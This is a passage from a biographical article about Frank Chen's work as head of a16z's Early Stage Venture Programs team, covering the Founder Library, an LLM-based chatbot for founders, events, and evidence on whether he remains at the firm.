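Chen next became head of the Early Stage Venture (ESV) Programs team. It is part of what a16z calls its ESV operating team, which supports founders and does not choose investments. The firm employs many such staff, and a16z's *Who We Are* lists marketing, recruiting, legal work and policy among their specialities. Most of these specialists can help only a limited number of companies at a time, whereas Chen's team makes things that many founders can use at once.

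According to his a16z biography, the main source on this job, he is responsible for "company-building enablement products", meaning tools and materials that help founders run a company.

One of these products is the Founder Library. The biography does not list its contents, but a reference collection of this kind can help people running a company for the first time. A founder who has only written software may have to hire a head of sales, set a price or prepare for a board meeting, and can look up how others have done it without waiting for someone at the firm to be free. Chen had overseen something similar in 2017, the AI Playbook, though that was a public website about one technology.

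Chen is also responsible for a chatbot built on a large language model, which lets founders ask a question without knowing which document to open. His biography mentions it together with the Founder Library, so the library is probably its source material, but a16z doesn't describe how the chatbot works. Many such tools search a collection for relevant passages, from which the language model then writes an answer. If this one does too, its answers can reflect the firm's own advice as well as what the model learned in training, although the model may still misread a passage or miss an important exception.

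The events are for founders and their leadership teams. a16z published a transcript from one called "Time to Build Los Angeles", which gives an idea of what Time to Build events could be like. The firm invited local investors, founders and company managers from a range of industries to talk about building companies in the city. Katia Ameri, a partner at a16z, opened with a presentation on the Los Angeles start-up scene. A panel then discussed why the city was at a turning point, what outsiders got wrong about it and what makes a good meme. Frank Chen is not mentioned in the transcript, and the Chen on the panel was Andrew Chen, also of a16z.

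The biography gives only the name of the Master Class events. In a master class, an expert normally teaches people who already know the basics, a format that would suit a company's senior managers as well as its founders.

No source gives the date when Chen started this job, but it must have been after his time at TxO and before July 2026, when the biography already described it. Ampadu's first signed announcement makes a move around 2022 or early 2023 plausible, though Chen could have given up TxO and taken on ESV Programs at different times. The chatbot suggests that the biography dates from after late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared and companies began building such tools in large numbers, but Chen may have been in the job for a while before the chatbot existed.

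### Whether Chen has left a16z

The latest dated evidence of Chen's position is his a16z biography as of 4 July 2026, which describes him in the present tense as head of ESV Programs. The Org also listed him as a current partner on 8 January 2026. There is no known farewell note, news report or announcement from a new employer to show that he has left a16z.

The biography is the better evidence, because it comes from Chen's employer and describes a specific job. The listing does not mention ESV Programs, and it shows Chen with no direct reports, which is odd for the head of a team. It may be out of date.

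Even the firm's own pages can be out of date. The newest work listed under Chen's biography is the podcast on the semiconductor shortage, so the page is no evidence of recent work. In October 2026, Primack (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for the news site Axios, that a16z had laid off most of a 34-person team that helped its companies recruit staff, and that everyone on the team was still listed on the firm's website. However, that report came out soon after the news broke, whereas Chen's page would have to have been wrong for months or years if he had left long ago.

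Other departures from the firm have been public. Connie Chan announced in 2024 that she was stepping back, and the press reported Ampadu's farewell note. Chen, who had been at a16z almost since its launch, might well have announced his departure too, but staff who are not general partners can also leave without any announcement. On this evidence Chen was very probably still at the firm in mid-2026, and he may well be there now.

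The recruiting layoffs raise the possibility of changes closer to Chen's work. According to Primack, a16z planned to let each investment group build its own recruiting team instead of relying on a central one. Chen's team already belongs to early-stage investing, and there is no report that the reorganisation affected it.
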